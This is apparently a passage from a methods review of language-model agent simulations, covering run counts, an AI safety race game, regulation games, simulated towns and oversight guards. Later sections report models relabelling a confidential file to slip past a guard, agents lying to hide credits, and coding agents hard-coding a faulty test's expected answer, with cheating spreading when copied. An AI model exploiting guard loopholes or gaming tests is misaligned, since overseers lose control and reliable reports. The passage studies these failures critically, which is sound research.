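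This leaves many studies with very few observations, so their tests can detect little. Zheng and colleagues used a permutation test, which considers every way of dividing the runs between the two conditions and counts how many give a difference at least as large as the real one. With three runs in each condition, there are only 20 ways to divide them. Swapping the two groups always gives an equally large difference in the other direction, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. When runs are too expensive to repeat many times, a real effect may look like noise, which is the opposite of the danger White and colleagues describe.

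The number of runs varies widely between studies. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier studies for relying on single runs and uses 30 runs of a simulated online forum. *SocioVerse2* (2026) uses three runs per language model on a set of classic simulations, but only one for its forecasts of real economic data, because each of those runs covers several years and costs too much to repeat. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) finds that many benchmarks for individual AI agents still report a single run with no uncertainty interval. A researcher who runs one simulated society per model can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or from chance.

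A study with many runs may also have used only a few seeds. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how agents' opinions converge, reports 468 runs across combinations of models, topics, social networks and strategies, but used only three seeds. Runs with the same seed start with the same population. The authors therefore say that their tests show consistency across the combinations they tried, "not generalization".

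Different prompts produce variation that new seeds don't capture. A researcher who runs one market prompt 1,000 times learns a lot about that prompt but little about how the model would respond to different wording. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore groups a model's answers by prompt before calculating its statistics. For one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have overstated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

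The model may change during a study because companies update the models they offer online. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeepSeek, the runs with discussion used one version name and the runs without it used another, and nobody recorded the exact versions. Part of the measured effect of discussion could therefore come from the difference between versions. More runs of the same kind would only measure the combined effect more precisely. To separate the effect of discussion from that of the version, researchers would have to run both conditions on the same recorded version, or alternate between conditions so that an update affects both equally.

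## The same race played by people and by language models

Researchers can test whether a simulation's agents behave like anyone outside it by giving the same game to people or to trained models. Rerunning the simulation can't test this, yet such comparisons are rare. One exception is a stylised AI race. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment in which people played the race for money, along with an evolutionary model of it. In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared those people and that model with several language models.

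### The rules of the race

Two players each run a company that is developing a technology. In every round, both choose at the same time whether to work safely or unsafely. Safe work moves a company forward by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5. Each choice also earns an immediate payoff:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Work safely | 1 | 0.6 |
| Work unsafely | 2.4 | 2 |

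These numbers come from the formula for market income in Han and colleagues' original race model, so the experiment shares some of that model's assumptions.

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so the average length is nine rounds. The company with the most steps wins a prize of 100, and tied companies get 50 each.

A winner or tied winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The probability of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company worked unsafely. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that worked unsafely in six of nine rounds has a 40% chance of losing everything. A company that loses the race can't suffer a setback, even if it worked unsafely.

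The table gives a player's average earnings from the whole race.

| Player's strategy and rival's strategy | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe against always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe against always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe against always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe first, then copying, against always unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

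If players had to be either always safe or always unsafe, being unsafe would be the better choice against either type of rival at 10% risk. At 60% and 90% risk, each player would do best to match the other, so it would be stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe.

The player in the last row of the table starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival. It stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it loses the prize but also escapes the risk, as in the original race model. At 90% risk, this earns more than racing to win, so mutual recklessness is no longer stable. Fernández Domingos and Han find that starting safe and then copying is the only equilibrium at that risk level.

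That result depends on the rule that losers face no risk. If the setback could also hit losers, the copying strategy would earn about 3.3 against an always-unsafe rival at 90% risk, less than the 6.8 from always being unsafe. It would then be stable again for both players to be always unsafe, though mutual safety would also be stable.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. Each person played one race against one rival for a prize worth £2.

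Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to work safely more often at 90% risk than at 60%, and they expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they worked unsafely. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people worked unsafely 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% of the time at 90%.

This null result is informative because the evolutionary model, at its reference setting, predicts that unsafe work falls from 98.0% to 1.9% between those two risk levels. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight effect, but given how much participants varied, the true difference is probably less than 10 percentage points in either direction. People clearly didn't behave as the model predicts at that setting.

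The researchers then added the 10% condition because an updated version of their model predicted a clearer difference there. Unsafe work was indeed more common, at 64.0%, and simple comparisons with each of the other conditions were barely significant (p = 0.049). However, these comparisons treat the two people in a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. Neither difference was significant in a regression that grouped people by pair and adjusted for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

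The three conditions also ran in different periods and had different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69% of the participants analysed at 10% risk, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. Some of the difference between conditions could therefore come from who took part.

### The rival's last move and falling behind

After finding no support for either hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to work unsafely after their rival had done so. In one regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. People who worked unsafely in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

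Their paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, refers to a different pattern, which has weaker evidence. In their fullest regression, the effect of a player's position depends on what both players did in the previous round. The coefficients imply the following changes in the odds of unsafe work for each extra step a player is ahead.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of unsafe work |
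|---|---|
| Both worked safely | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both worked unsafely | +23% |

So the estimates fit the title when the player has just worked safely, but go in the opposite direction when the player has just worked unsafely. Even the figure for two safe players is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression omits the player's first-round choice.

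The preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe work, also gives less support to both patterns. The effects of the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and of race position (p = 0.064) both fall just short of the usual significance threshold. One likely reason is that two players who have influenced each other for several rounds end up behaving alike, and the other regressions attribute some of this similarity to the rival's latest move.

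Fernández Domingos and Han say that these findings are exploratory and don't establish causes. A new experiment could test them directly. For example, researchers could pair people with a scripted rival whose moves they choose at random, so that any difference in people's replies would have to come from those moves.

### What a good fit is worth

The evolutionary model has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival after the first round, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han chose these strategies after seeing that people responded to their rivals and that first-round choices predicted later ones. Players copy one another's strategies as in the original race model, and β sets how strongly payoffs affect this copying. Players also sometimes switch to a random strategy.

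The reference setting has a β of 2, so when a player compares itself with one that earns 2 more, it has a 98% chance of copying that player. The model fits people best with a β of 0.01 and players switching at random 5% of the time. At that β, the chance of copying a player that earns 50 more is only 62%.

The fitted model reproduces the general pattern of more unsafe work at 10% risk and little difference between 60% and 90%. But a model in which payoffs had no influence would come fairly close too. Each of the four strategies has a mirror image that swaps safe and unsafe work. If copying is completely random, each strategy is as common as its mirror image in the long run, so the model predicts exactly 50% unsafe work at every risk level. People's rates were 64% at 10% risk and 56% at both 60% and 90%. The payoffs therefore only have to move the prediction by 6 to 14 points, and the researchers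 could adjust two numbers to match three results.

Fernández Domingos and Han also explain people's behaviour partly with a result from the reference setting, which that behaviour contradicts. At that setting, the most common strategy changes clearly with the risk level: always unsafe at 10%, unsafe first and then copying at 60%, and safe first and then copying at 90%. At the setting that fits people's behaviour, the population is a much more even mixture of all four strategies.

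The low value of β is not absurd in itself. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) measured how people copy one another by having 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma for small sums, and estimated a β of about 1.2 per euro. Converted to money at the race experiment's exchange rate for points, the fitted β is 0.5 per pound, or about 0.4 per euro, which is roughly a third of that estimate. The reference β is about 70 times the estimate. Modellers who choose such a high value assume that people respond to tiny differences in payoff far more reliably than those students did.

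The students also changed strategy for no apparent reason much more often than most models assume. Players switched 25% to 28% of the time even when all four neighbours were using the same strategy as them. Models predict that cooperation survives better when people keep the same neighbours, because cooperators can form clusters. With this much switching, Traulsen and colleagues found no stable clusters and no significant difference between fixed and changing neighbours. This is a reason for caution about race models in which the network of rivals determines how much unsafe work occurs.

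In the race experiment, however, nobody could copy a more successful player, because each person met only one rival and played only one race. The fitted β therefore mostly describes how noisy people's behaviour was, rather than how they copied each other. The fit shows that the data are compatible with a model in which players respond weakly to payoffs. To learn whether the model's four strategies explain anything, the researchers would have to use the model to predict the results of a new condition before running the experiment. Making losers face the setback risk would be a good choice, since that rule strongly affects the equilibrium at 90%.

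### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the race, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5 nano worked unsafely 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4 nano 54%. The Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People worked unsafely 56% of the time.

The next table shows unsafe work by risk level for five of the models. The figures for people exclude the first round, and each language model's figures come from ten races at each risk level.

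| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, reference setting | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

All these players faced the same payoffs and risks. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while GPT-5 nano hardly responded to it. None of the five showed the sudden switch to safety that the evolutionary model predicts between 60% and 90% risk.

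Claude Opus 5 did switch suddenly, working unsafely almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. It worked unsafely 33% of the time overall, so it was presumably also safe nearly all the time at 60%, where the evolutionary model predicts 98% unsafe work. These choices earn the most if both players always make the same choice, because two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones once the risk exceeds about 13%. They make good sense for a model playing against its own copy, though the experiment doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 reasoned this way.

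The researchers warn against treating the gap between the evolutionary model and the language models as a failed test of the theory, because "their units are different." The evolutionary model predicts how common each strategy becomes in a population where players copy each other and try out strategies. The experiment records what one language model does when prompted to play. The gap still matters to anyone who wants to use the evolutionary model to forecast what AI agents will do in a race.

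### Similar averages, different behaviour

GPT-5.4 nano was close to people in its early-round rate (54% against 56%), but not in what predicted its choices. The researchers trained a separate statistical model for each group of players to predict a player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4 nano, and none of the other facts predicted GPT-5.4 nano's choices well either. A rule that made rivals' safety work more visible might therefore affect people a lot and GPT-5.4 nano very little, which would make GPT-5.4 nano a poor stand-in for people in a test of that rule. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people more closely in the weight on the rival's last move, at 51%, although it worked unsafely less than half as often as they did.

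People's play also varied much more than a single model's. The researchers grouped similar histories of the first five rounds and found eleven groups. People appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's histories fell into three.

This comparison is slightly biased against the language models, since many races played by one model are more like many races played by one person than like races played by a crowd. But researchers also substitute one model for a crowd when they fill a simulated society with its copies. Their simulated population would be far more uniform than a human one, and comparing averages wouldn't reveal this if the two happened to match.

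The number of players may also affect the results. In races with three to five players, GPT-5.4 nano worked unsafely 84% to 87% of the time, far more than in the two-player race. The researchers don't conclude that larger groups caused the increase, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed, and these races had no matched two-player version. Still, someone who had measured the model only in the two-player race would have badly underestimated how often it worked unsafely in the larger ones.

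### Checking whether a model can follow the game

A language model can return a valid move without understanding the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* therefore includes a comprehension audit, in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered questions about the rules and particular moments in a race. The researchers scored 685 answers.

| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
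| Payoff from a single round | 100.0% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state of a race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen could repeat the rules but usually failed to apply them over time. Someone who tested only its knowledge of the rules would have concluded that it understood the game. Showing it the result of the relevant calculation raised its accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%.

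When the prompt presented the race as a story about technology, Qwen worked safely every time at all three risk levels. It probably wasn't weighing the risk, because the audit found that it couldn't update the state of a race or calculate an expected payoff. Other stories with the same rules produced rates of unsafe work from 0% to about 33%.

Even the letters used for the two choices seemed to matter when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with P and Q. Qwen played differently under six of the stories than under a plain abstract description when P stood for safe work, but the story made no difference when Q did. The researchers treat this as a warning sign rather than a firm finding, partly because Qwen also failed the comprehension test for these versions and got only 12.5% of its updates right.

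Only Qwen took the full audit, so we don't know how well the seven models in the main comparison could follow the race. Larger models may do much better. Until someone tests them, a flat response to risk like GPT-5 nano's has at least two possible explanations: the model favors safe work whatever the risk, or it hasn't worked out what the risk implies.

### A regulation game with two stable outcomes

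An earlier project put language models into a game about AI regulation. The game comes from *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), which models users, developers and regulators as three populations that copy successful strategies. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them.

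In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt the system, whether or not they enforce anything. If a share x of users trust the system and a share y of developers comply, the difference between what an enforcing regulator earns and what a lax one earns is

−c − x(1 − y)v,

where c is the cost of enforcement and v is the extra cost of punishing a developer. This is always negative, so enforcement never pays. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that regulators need incentives to do their job, which is a stipulated result given how the model pays them.

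They then consider two remedies. Governments can reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, or users can trust the system only if its regulator has a good reputation. Under this conditional trust, a lax regulator loses its funding.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave these payoffs to GPT-4o and Mistral Large, two models from 2024. In each game, one model played the user, the developer and the regulator. Conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models in single-round games. GPT-4o's users trusted more, its developers complied more and its regulators enforced more. Mistral Large moved toward an outcome in which users didn't trust, developers didn't comply and regulators didn't enforce.

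When enforcement takes little from the regulator's payoff, full cooperation and no cooperation are both stable outcomes. If everyone cooperates, the user earns 4 and the developer and regulator earn 3.5 each. A developer that stopped complying would drop to 2.5, and a regulator that stopped enforcing would drop to zero. If nobody cooperates, all three earn nothing, but no one can gain by changing alone. Even perfectly rational players could end up in either outcome, so the payoffs alone aren't enough to predict which one they will reach.

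When enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator that enforces the rules on a compliant developer loses 1, so the cooperative outcome is no longer stable. Mistral Large's behaviour then agreed with the theory, but GPT-4o still tended toward trust and compliance.

Playing ten rounds changed the results again. GPT-4o's developers and regulators began by cooperating and gradually did so less. Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered, and it mostly favoured trust even under conditional trust, the reverse of its behaviour in a single round. Whether conditional trust appeared to make AI safer therefore depended on the model and the number of rounds. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models were partly reflecting what their training data contained about real regulators. They also warn that the choice of language model has a "profound impact" on the results, much as the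 choice of participants does in an experiment with people.

This study used FAIRGAME, software that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues built to make such comparisons easier (*FAIRGAME*, 2025). A researcher supplies a file with the payoffs and settings and a template that describes the game in words. The program combines them into a prompt for each agent, collects the agents' choices, and calculates their payoffs itself. The researcher can easily change the model or the language of the prompt while keeping the payoffs fixed.

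The team tried it on two classic games with four models and five languages, for a total of 72,000 decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B generally became more cooperative over ten rounds. GPT-4o became more cooperative under the harshest set of payoffs and more selfish under the other two. Results also varied between languages, although the payoffs were identical and native speakers had checked the translations.

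Language models may also recognise a well-known game and draw on text about it from their training data. When the researchers disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a story about survivors of a plane crash, the models still identified it when asked. This makes it hard to tell whether a model is responding to the payoffs or repeating familiar advice about the game.

### Knowing the payoffs without acting on them

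A language model might ignore the risk because it can't do the arithmetic, as Qwen's audit suggests. But *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that models can identify the choice with the higher payoff and still not make it. The study gave five models a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120 units, there is a probability p that everyone loses what they have left.

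If each player pays an equal share of the target, which is 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Paying is therefore better for the group when p is above 50%, and contributing nothing is better when p is below 50%. At 10% risk, for example, each player keeps 36 on average if nobody contributes.

Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, although this could only cost them money. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which plan paid better and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing about the same amount.

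The prompt hinted at an equal split and told players that the group "must" reach its target, so the models might just have been following instructions. Huynh and colleagues tested this by removing the hints and, separately, by using more neutral wording, but neither change had much effect. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

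These results help explain why the same payoffs can produce different behaviour. In an evolutionary model, payoffs directly determine which strategies spread. A language model receives them as information in a prompt, so the researcher sets the rules of the game, but the model's training influences whether it tries to earn as much as possible, split things fairly or do what the wording seems to call for.

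Huynh and colleagues also put their measured payoffs into an evolutionary model to see which language model would take over if players copied those that earned more. With a population of six, all in the same game, the model that contributed least won. The game's payoff rules guarantee this, because players in the same game share the same fund and risk, so whoever contributes less always keeps more. With a population of 30 playing in random groups, a model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk. So even with payoffs from real language models, the researchers' choice of population size decided which model won.

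Payoffs alone don't show how AI agents would behave in a race, and neither does testing only the most convenient model. At 10% risk, with identical rules, GPT-5 nano worked unsafely 12% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 100% of the time. A regulator who had tested only one of them would have seen little need for a rule or thought it urgent, depending on the model.

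## Language-model agents in built worlds: what is still stipulated

In the race games, researchers fixed the payoffs and language models chose their own moves. Larger simulations put language models into whole towns, markets and governments, so researchers have to write much more that can settle a result in advance. They write the characters, the actions open to them, the code that decides which actions take effect, and sometimes the instructions for another language model that narrates events.

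Even when nobody has scripted the agents, a result is stipulated if every model run in the same world would have produced the same reported number.

### Personas that assign the behaviour

A researcher who wants a dishonest agent can tell a language model to play one, as in SWARM's trial with adversarial instructions. The persona works much like a type label. If a seller's prompt reads "cheat buyers whenever you can" and the seller cheats, the result is mostly evidence that the model follows instructions.

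*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of 576 language-model simulations, found that 50.6% of prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance. One study of fake news, for example, told its agents to show confirmation bias and then examined how their beliefs converged. By the review's standard, selfish personas are fine in a study of how selfish individuals share a public good, but not in a study of how agents in general share one.

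Neutral wording in prompts helps, but labels elsewhere in a simulation can still affect its results. The prompts in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describe its types of agent without evaluative language, and its simulated AI providers learn about a regulator's intervention only through its effects. But the simulation can also run without a language model. In that mode, how fast each provider updates its beliefs depends partly on words such as "aggressive" or "safety" in its profile, so some of the differences between providers come from the author's choice of words.

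### A town with a menu of crimes

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, placed ten language-model agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Each agent had a role, a memory and more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and trading. Its energy ran down constantly, and recharging cost credits. An agent died if its energy reached zero or the town voted to remove it. Akkil and colleagues compared five towns that differed only in the models running the agents.

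| Model | Agents alive at the end | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Extreme |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Extreme |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Low |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Medium |

Changing the model changed these outcomes, so the rules didn't fix them. It is harder to judge how reliable they are. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each town several times with similar overall results, but their published figures, and so each row of the table, come from one representative run of each town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who later rebuilt the town, describe the original study as having one run per model.

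The survival figures are also a poor measure of violence. The Gemini town was extremely violent but lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini town had little violence and lost all of them. After reading the released logs, Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded that the deaths appeared to come from lack of energy, not crime. Survival therefore depended largely on whether agents recharged.

The agents committed crimes using tools supplied to all of them for punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. The prompt described violence and theft as criminal, but also listed punching and intimidation among the ways to raise "Influence", one of the agent's four needs. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas, which is a reasonable aim, but a model that reads such a description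 may conclude that it is in a game where some characters are supposed to burn things down.

A menu of actions also limits what researchers will notice. The town's main crime measure counted only successful punches, thefts and arson, and the Claude town had none. Akkil and colleagues then searched the agents' messages for lies and checked them against the town's records. The Claude town had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases of agents pleading for credits while hiding the credits they had. These agents had no tool for lying and no role that called for it. The count is inflated because a claim sent to five neighbours counted five times.

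### The agent told to create conflict

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town because the original program isn't public. Their version used the released prompts and character profiles but had only 39 tools, and they ran each town for two or three simulated days. They replaced Grok 4.1 Fast, which was no longer available, with Grok 4.20. They completed 79 preregistered runs and 16 pilots. Because each condition had only three to five main runs, they used no significance tests.

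They also adjusted the town until its agents became violent. In the first two pilots every agent died from lack of energy, so they added paid work. Crime had gained the criminal nothing in the original town, so they added a reward for it, choosing the lowest of three levels that produced at least ten crimes a day. The violence in their baseline is therefore partly an input, so it can't confirm that the original result was reliable. They call their town a re-implementation, not a replication, and claim only to compare rules within it.

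In the second of the four studies, an agent called Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes, while the other nine agents averaged ten each. Anchor's profile, which came from the original study, includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggests physical confrontations as one means. All ten agents ran on the same model, so the difference came from the profile.

The same profile had much less effect on other models. Anchor committed no crimes in the original Claude town. In the original mixed town, Anchor was played by Gemini and committed three of the town's 237 violations, while two other Gemini agents committed 216. Researchers therefore have to measure a persona's effect separately for each model.

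This casts doubt on one of the original study's conclusions. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But in the mixed town Grok played only three of the ten roles, and Anchor wasn't one of them. If the older Grok also committed most of its crimes in one or two roles, its rate could have fallen without any influence from the neighbours. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would help separate these explanations.

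Most of the evidence on punishment also comes from Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the third study. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. This shows that sanctions didn't deter a Grok agent whose instructions asked for conflict. To find out whether sanctions deter language models more generally, researchers would have to run the town without Anchor or give several agents different reasons to offend.

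### Attempted and realised violations

Enforcement code can make a safety result certain before any model has acted. In the strictest version of the rebuilt town, the program refused every use of the crime tools, so none of the eight runs had any crimes, and no choice of model could have changed that. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say that this kind of prevention works "by construction".

The design still left open what the agents would attempt. Agents attempted more crimes under strict enforcement in the first study, where the program refused 87 attempts in three strict runs, compared with 37 completed crimes in three runs without enforcement. They attempted far fewer in the second study, where the program refused 37 attempts in five strict runs, compared with 191 completed crimes without enforcement. The difference between the studies may be chance, since there were few runs and 75 of the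 87 attempts came from one of them. Preventing crime didn't guarantee survival. One of the three crime-free towns in the first study lost seven of its ten agents, again from lack of energy.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) separates attempts from outcomes more systematically. An attempted violation occurs when the model chooses a forbidden action, and a realised violation occurs when that action takes effect. In the paper's scenario, a language model plans a task that involves a confidential file. It can give the file to a specialist in its own organisation, or to an outside specialist who may receive it only with approval. The outside route has a payoff of 10, or 9 with approval, while the payoff from the internal route varies from 10 down to 2.

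The study tested four models under six arrangements, including these four:

- **No institution** gives the model no rule against using the outside specialist.
- **The constitutional prompt** explains the rule in detail, but nothing enforces it.
- **The local guard** is a program that blocks actions forbidden by the file's current label.
- **The provenance guard** checks the file's original permissions instead, along with any later approval.

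Each arrangement had 384 episodes. Without a guard, every attempt takes effect, so the two counts are equal.

| Arrangement | Episodes with an attempted violation | Episodes with a realised violation |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | 46 | 46 |
| Constitutional prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Local guard | 46 | 22 |
| Provenance guard | 51 | 0 |

The two zeros in the last column mean different things. Under the constitutional prompt, any of the models could have broken the rule and none did, so that zero is a measurement, compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. The provenance guard applies the same rule that defines a violation, so its result would have been zero with any model, and running more episodes could reveal only a bug in the code.

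The 51 attempts, or 13% of episodes, are more informative about the models because they give a rough idea of what might happen if the guard failed. The figure could be too high, because the prompt said that a model would keep control after a refusal, so the model had little reason not to try. In 44 of the 51 episodes, the model went on to finish the task by permitted means. This is also a real finding, since a guard that stops all useful work would be much less attractive.

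The local guard's 22 failures reflect both a weakness built into the experiment and the models' measured response to it. In a quarter of the episodes, a model could change the file's label through an ordinary step, and the guard would then let the file out. Abdullah X says that the possibility of failure was "built into the treatment" and that the open question was whether models would use it. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 18 of its 24 opportunities and Mistral Small 4 in four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini never did. The prompt disclosed that the guard checks the current label, so models might find the loophole less often without that hint.

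The paper also compares the 22 failures with the provenance guard's zero and reports a p-value of 4.77 × 10⁻⁷. This is 2 × (1/2)²², the chance that 22 coin tosses all land the same way. The provenance guard couldn't fail, so any 22 failures by the other guard would have produced this p-value. The p-value therefore adds no evidence about how well the provenance guard works.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues handled a similar problem well in their fourth study, where one organisation ran the town's enforcement and was scripted to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, erased the evidence and filed false reports against others. All 55 false reports succeeded when that organisation judged them, and none did when the other organisations checked a shared record. The preregistration listed these outcomes as checks, because the design was expected to produce them, and its hypotheses were about what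 the agents would do. The researchers predicted that victims would stop reporting crimes once their reports had no effect. Instead, the honest organisations' complaints rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second.

The paper's abstract presents the shared record's success against the cheating host as a result, without making this distinction. Two of the three authors designed the record system, as they disclose, so readers have more reason to notice which findings could have gone against it.

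### Events that a narrator invents

In some simulations a language model also plays the world. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, present Concordia, the library that SWARM used for one of its trials. Each agent describes in words what it wants to do. A narrator called the Game Master, modelled on the storyteller in games like Dungeons & Dragons, then decides what happens. In simplified notation,

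event ~ p( · | state of the world, attempted action),

where p is a language model's distribution over possible texts. The Game Master also decides what each agent observes and controls everything in the world that the agents don't. Harm can therefore enter in two places, through an action that an agent attempts or through an event that the narrator adds.

Two governance simulations built with Concordia produced misbehaviour that their author described as "not scripted". In one, twelve agents with cooperative goals ran a digital economy. Within two steps there were signs of tampering with audit records, and a phishing campaign was targeting engineers. The other simulated a national government and produced a leaked recording, hidden financial channels and a corrupt central message archive.

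The author's account doesn't identify an agent that chose to do any of these things. One agent detected the tampering, but the account doesn't name a culprit. The archive was corrupt before the simulated crisis began, so the agents' actions during the crisis can't have caused the corruption. It seems more likely that the narrator made up these incidents, or that an agent did while describing what it had discovered. A cast that includes a fraud investigator and an arbitrator makes a story about fraud more likely. The incidents may well have been unscripted, but that doesn't mean the agents misbehaved.

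To tell whether an agent or the narrator introduced sabotage, a researcher could read in the logs what each agent attempted before the narrator replied, and count sabotage only when an agent attempted it. Rerunning the simulation with agents that do nothing would also help, since any phishing campaign that still appeared must have come from the narrator.

Researchers can also let ordinary code decide the events that matter, as Concordia allows for quantities such as money. *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures how well language models simulate an environment by comparing the changes they predict with those the real code produces. The code supplies the right answer for a software environment, but nobody has such a reference for how a national government responds to a leak.

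### Cheating that nobody assigned

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied misbehaviour without assigning it to the agents. In 17 preregistered experiments, agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Every prompt forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the problem, or cheat by returning the answer the faulty test expected.

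Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read each other's earlier submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

This comparison may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. It appears to come from live teams, where a problem that tempted one agent would probably tempt its teammates too. Vaid also ran experiments with planted records, which avoid this difficulty, and the effect was still large. 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna's agents cheated when the record held no cheat, and 96% did when it held one accepted cheat. One accepted cheat also raised the rate for two other models: GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17% to 58%.

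Luna's starting cheating rate of 44% is probably due largely to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents had no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated with this sentence and 4 of 68 without it. The sentence accurately describes the grading and doesn't ask anyone to cheat, but the paper's finding that cheating "emerges spontaneously" still depends heavily on wording the researcher supplied.

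Several controls help show what drives the copying. Vaid showed agents the same cheating code and changed only its label. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Language models checked the code flagged as cheating without knowing which condition it came from.

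Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three further rounds, the overall cheating rate reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

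Agents rarely cheated when the record was empty. Only 2 of 159 did so in teams of 256, and none of 155 in teams of seven. However, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test and no one cheat, so some of the cheating near a cheater may have been a response to honest neighbours' failures. Cheating also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second one.

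Vaid acknowledges that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and that most experiments began with a planted cheat. The results also vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This variation limits how far the finding extends, but also shows that the set-up didn't force agents to cheat.

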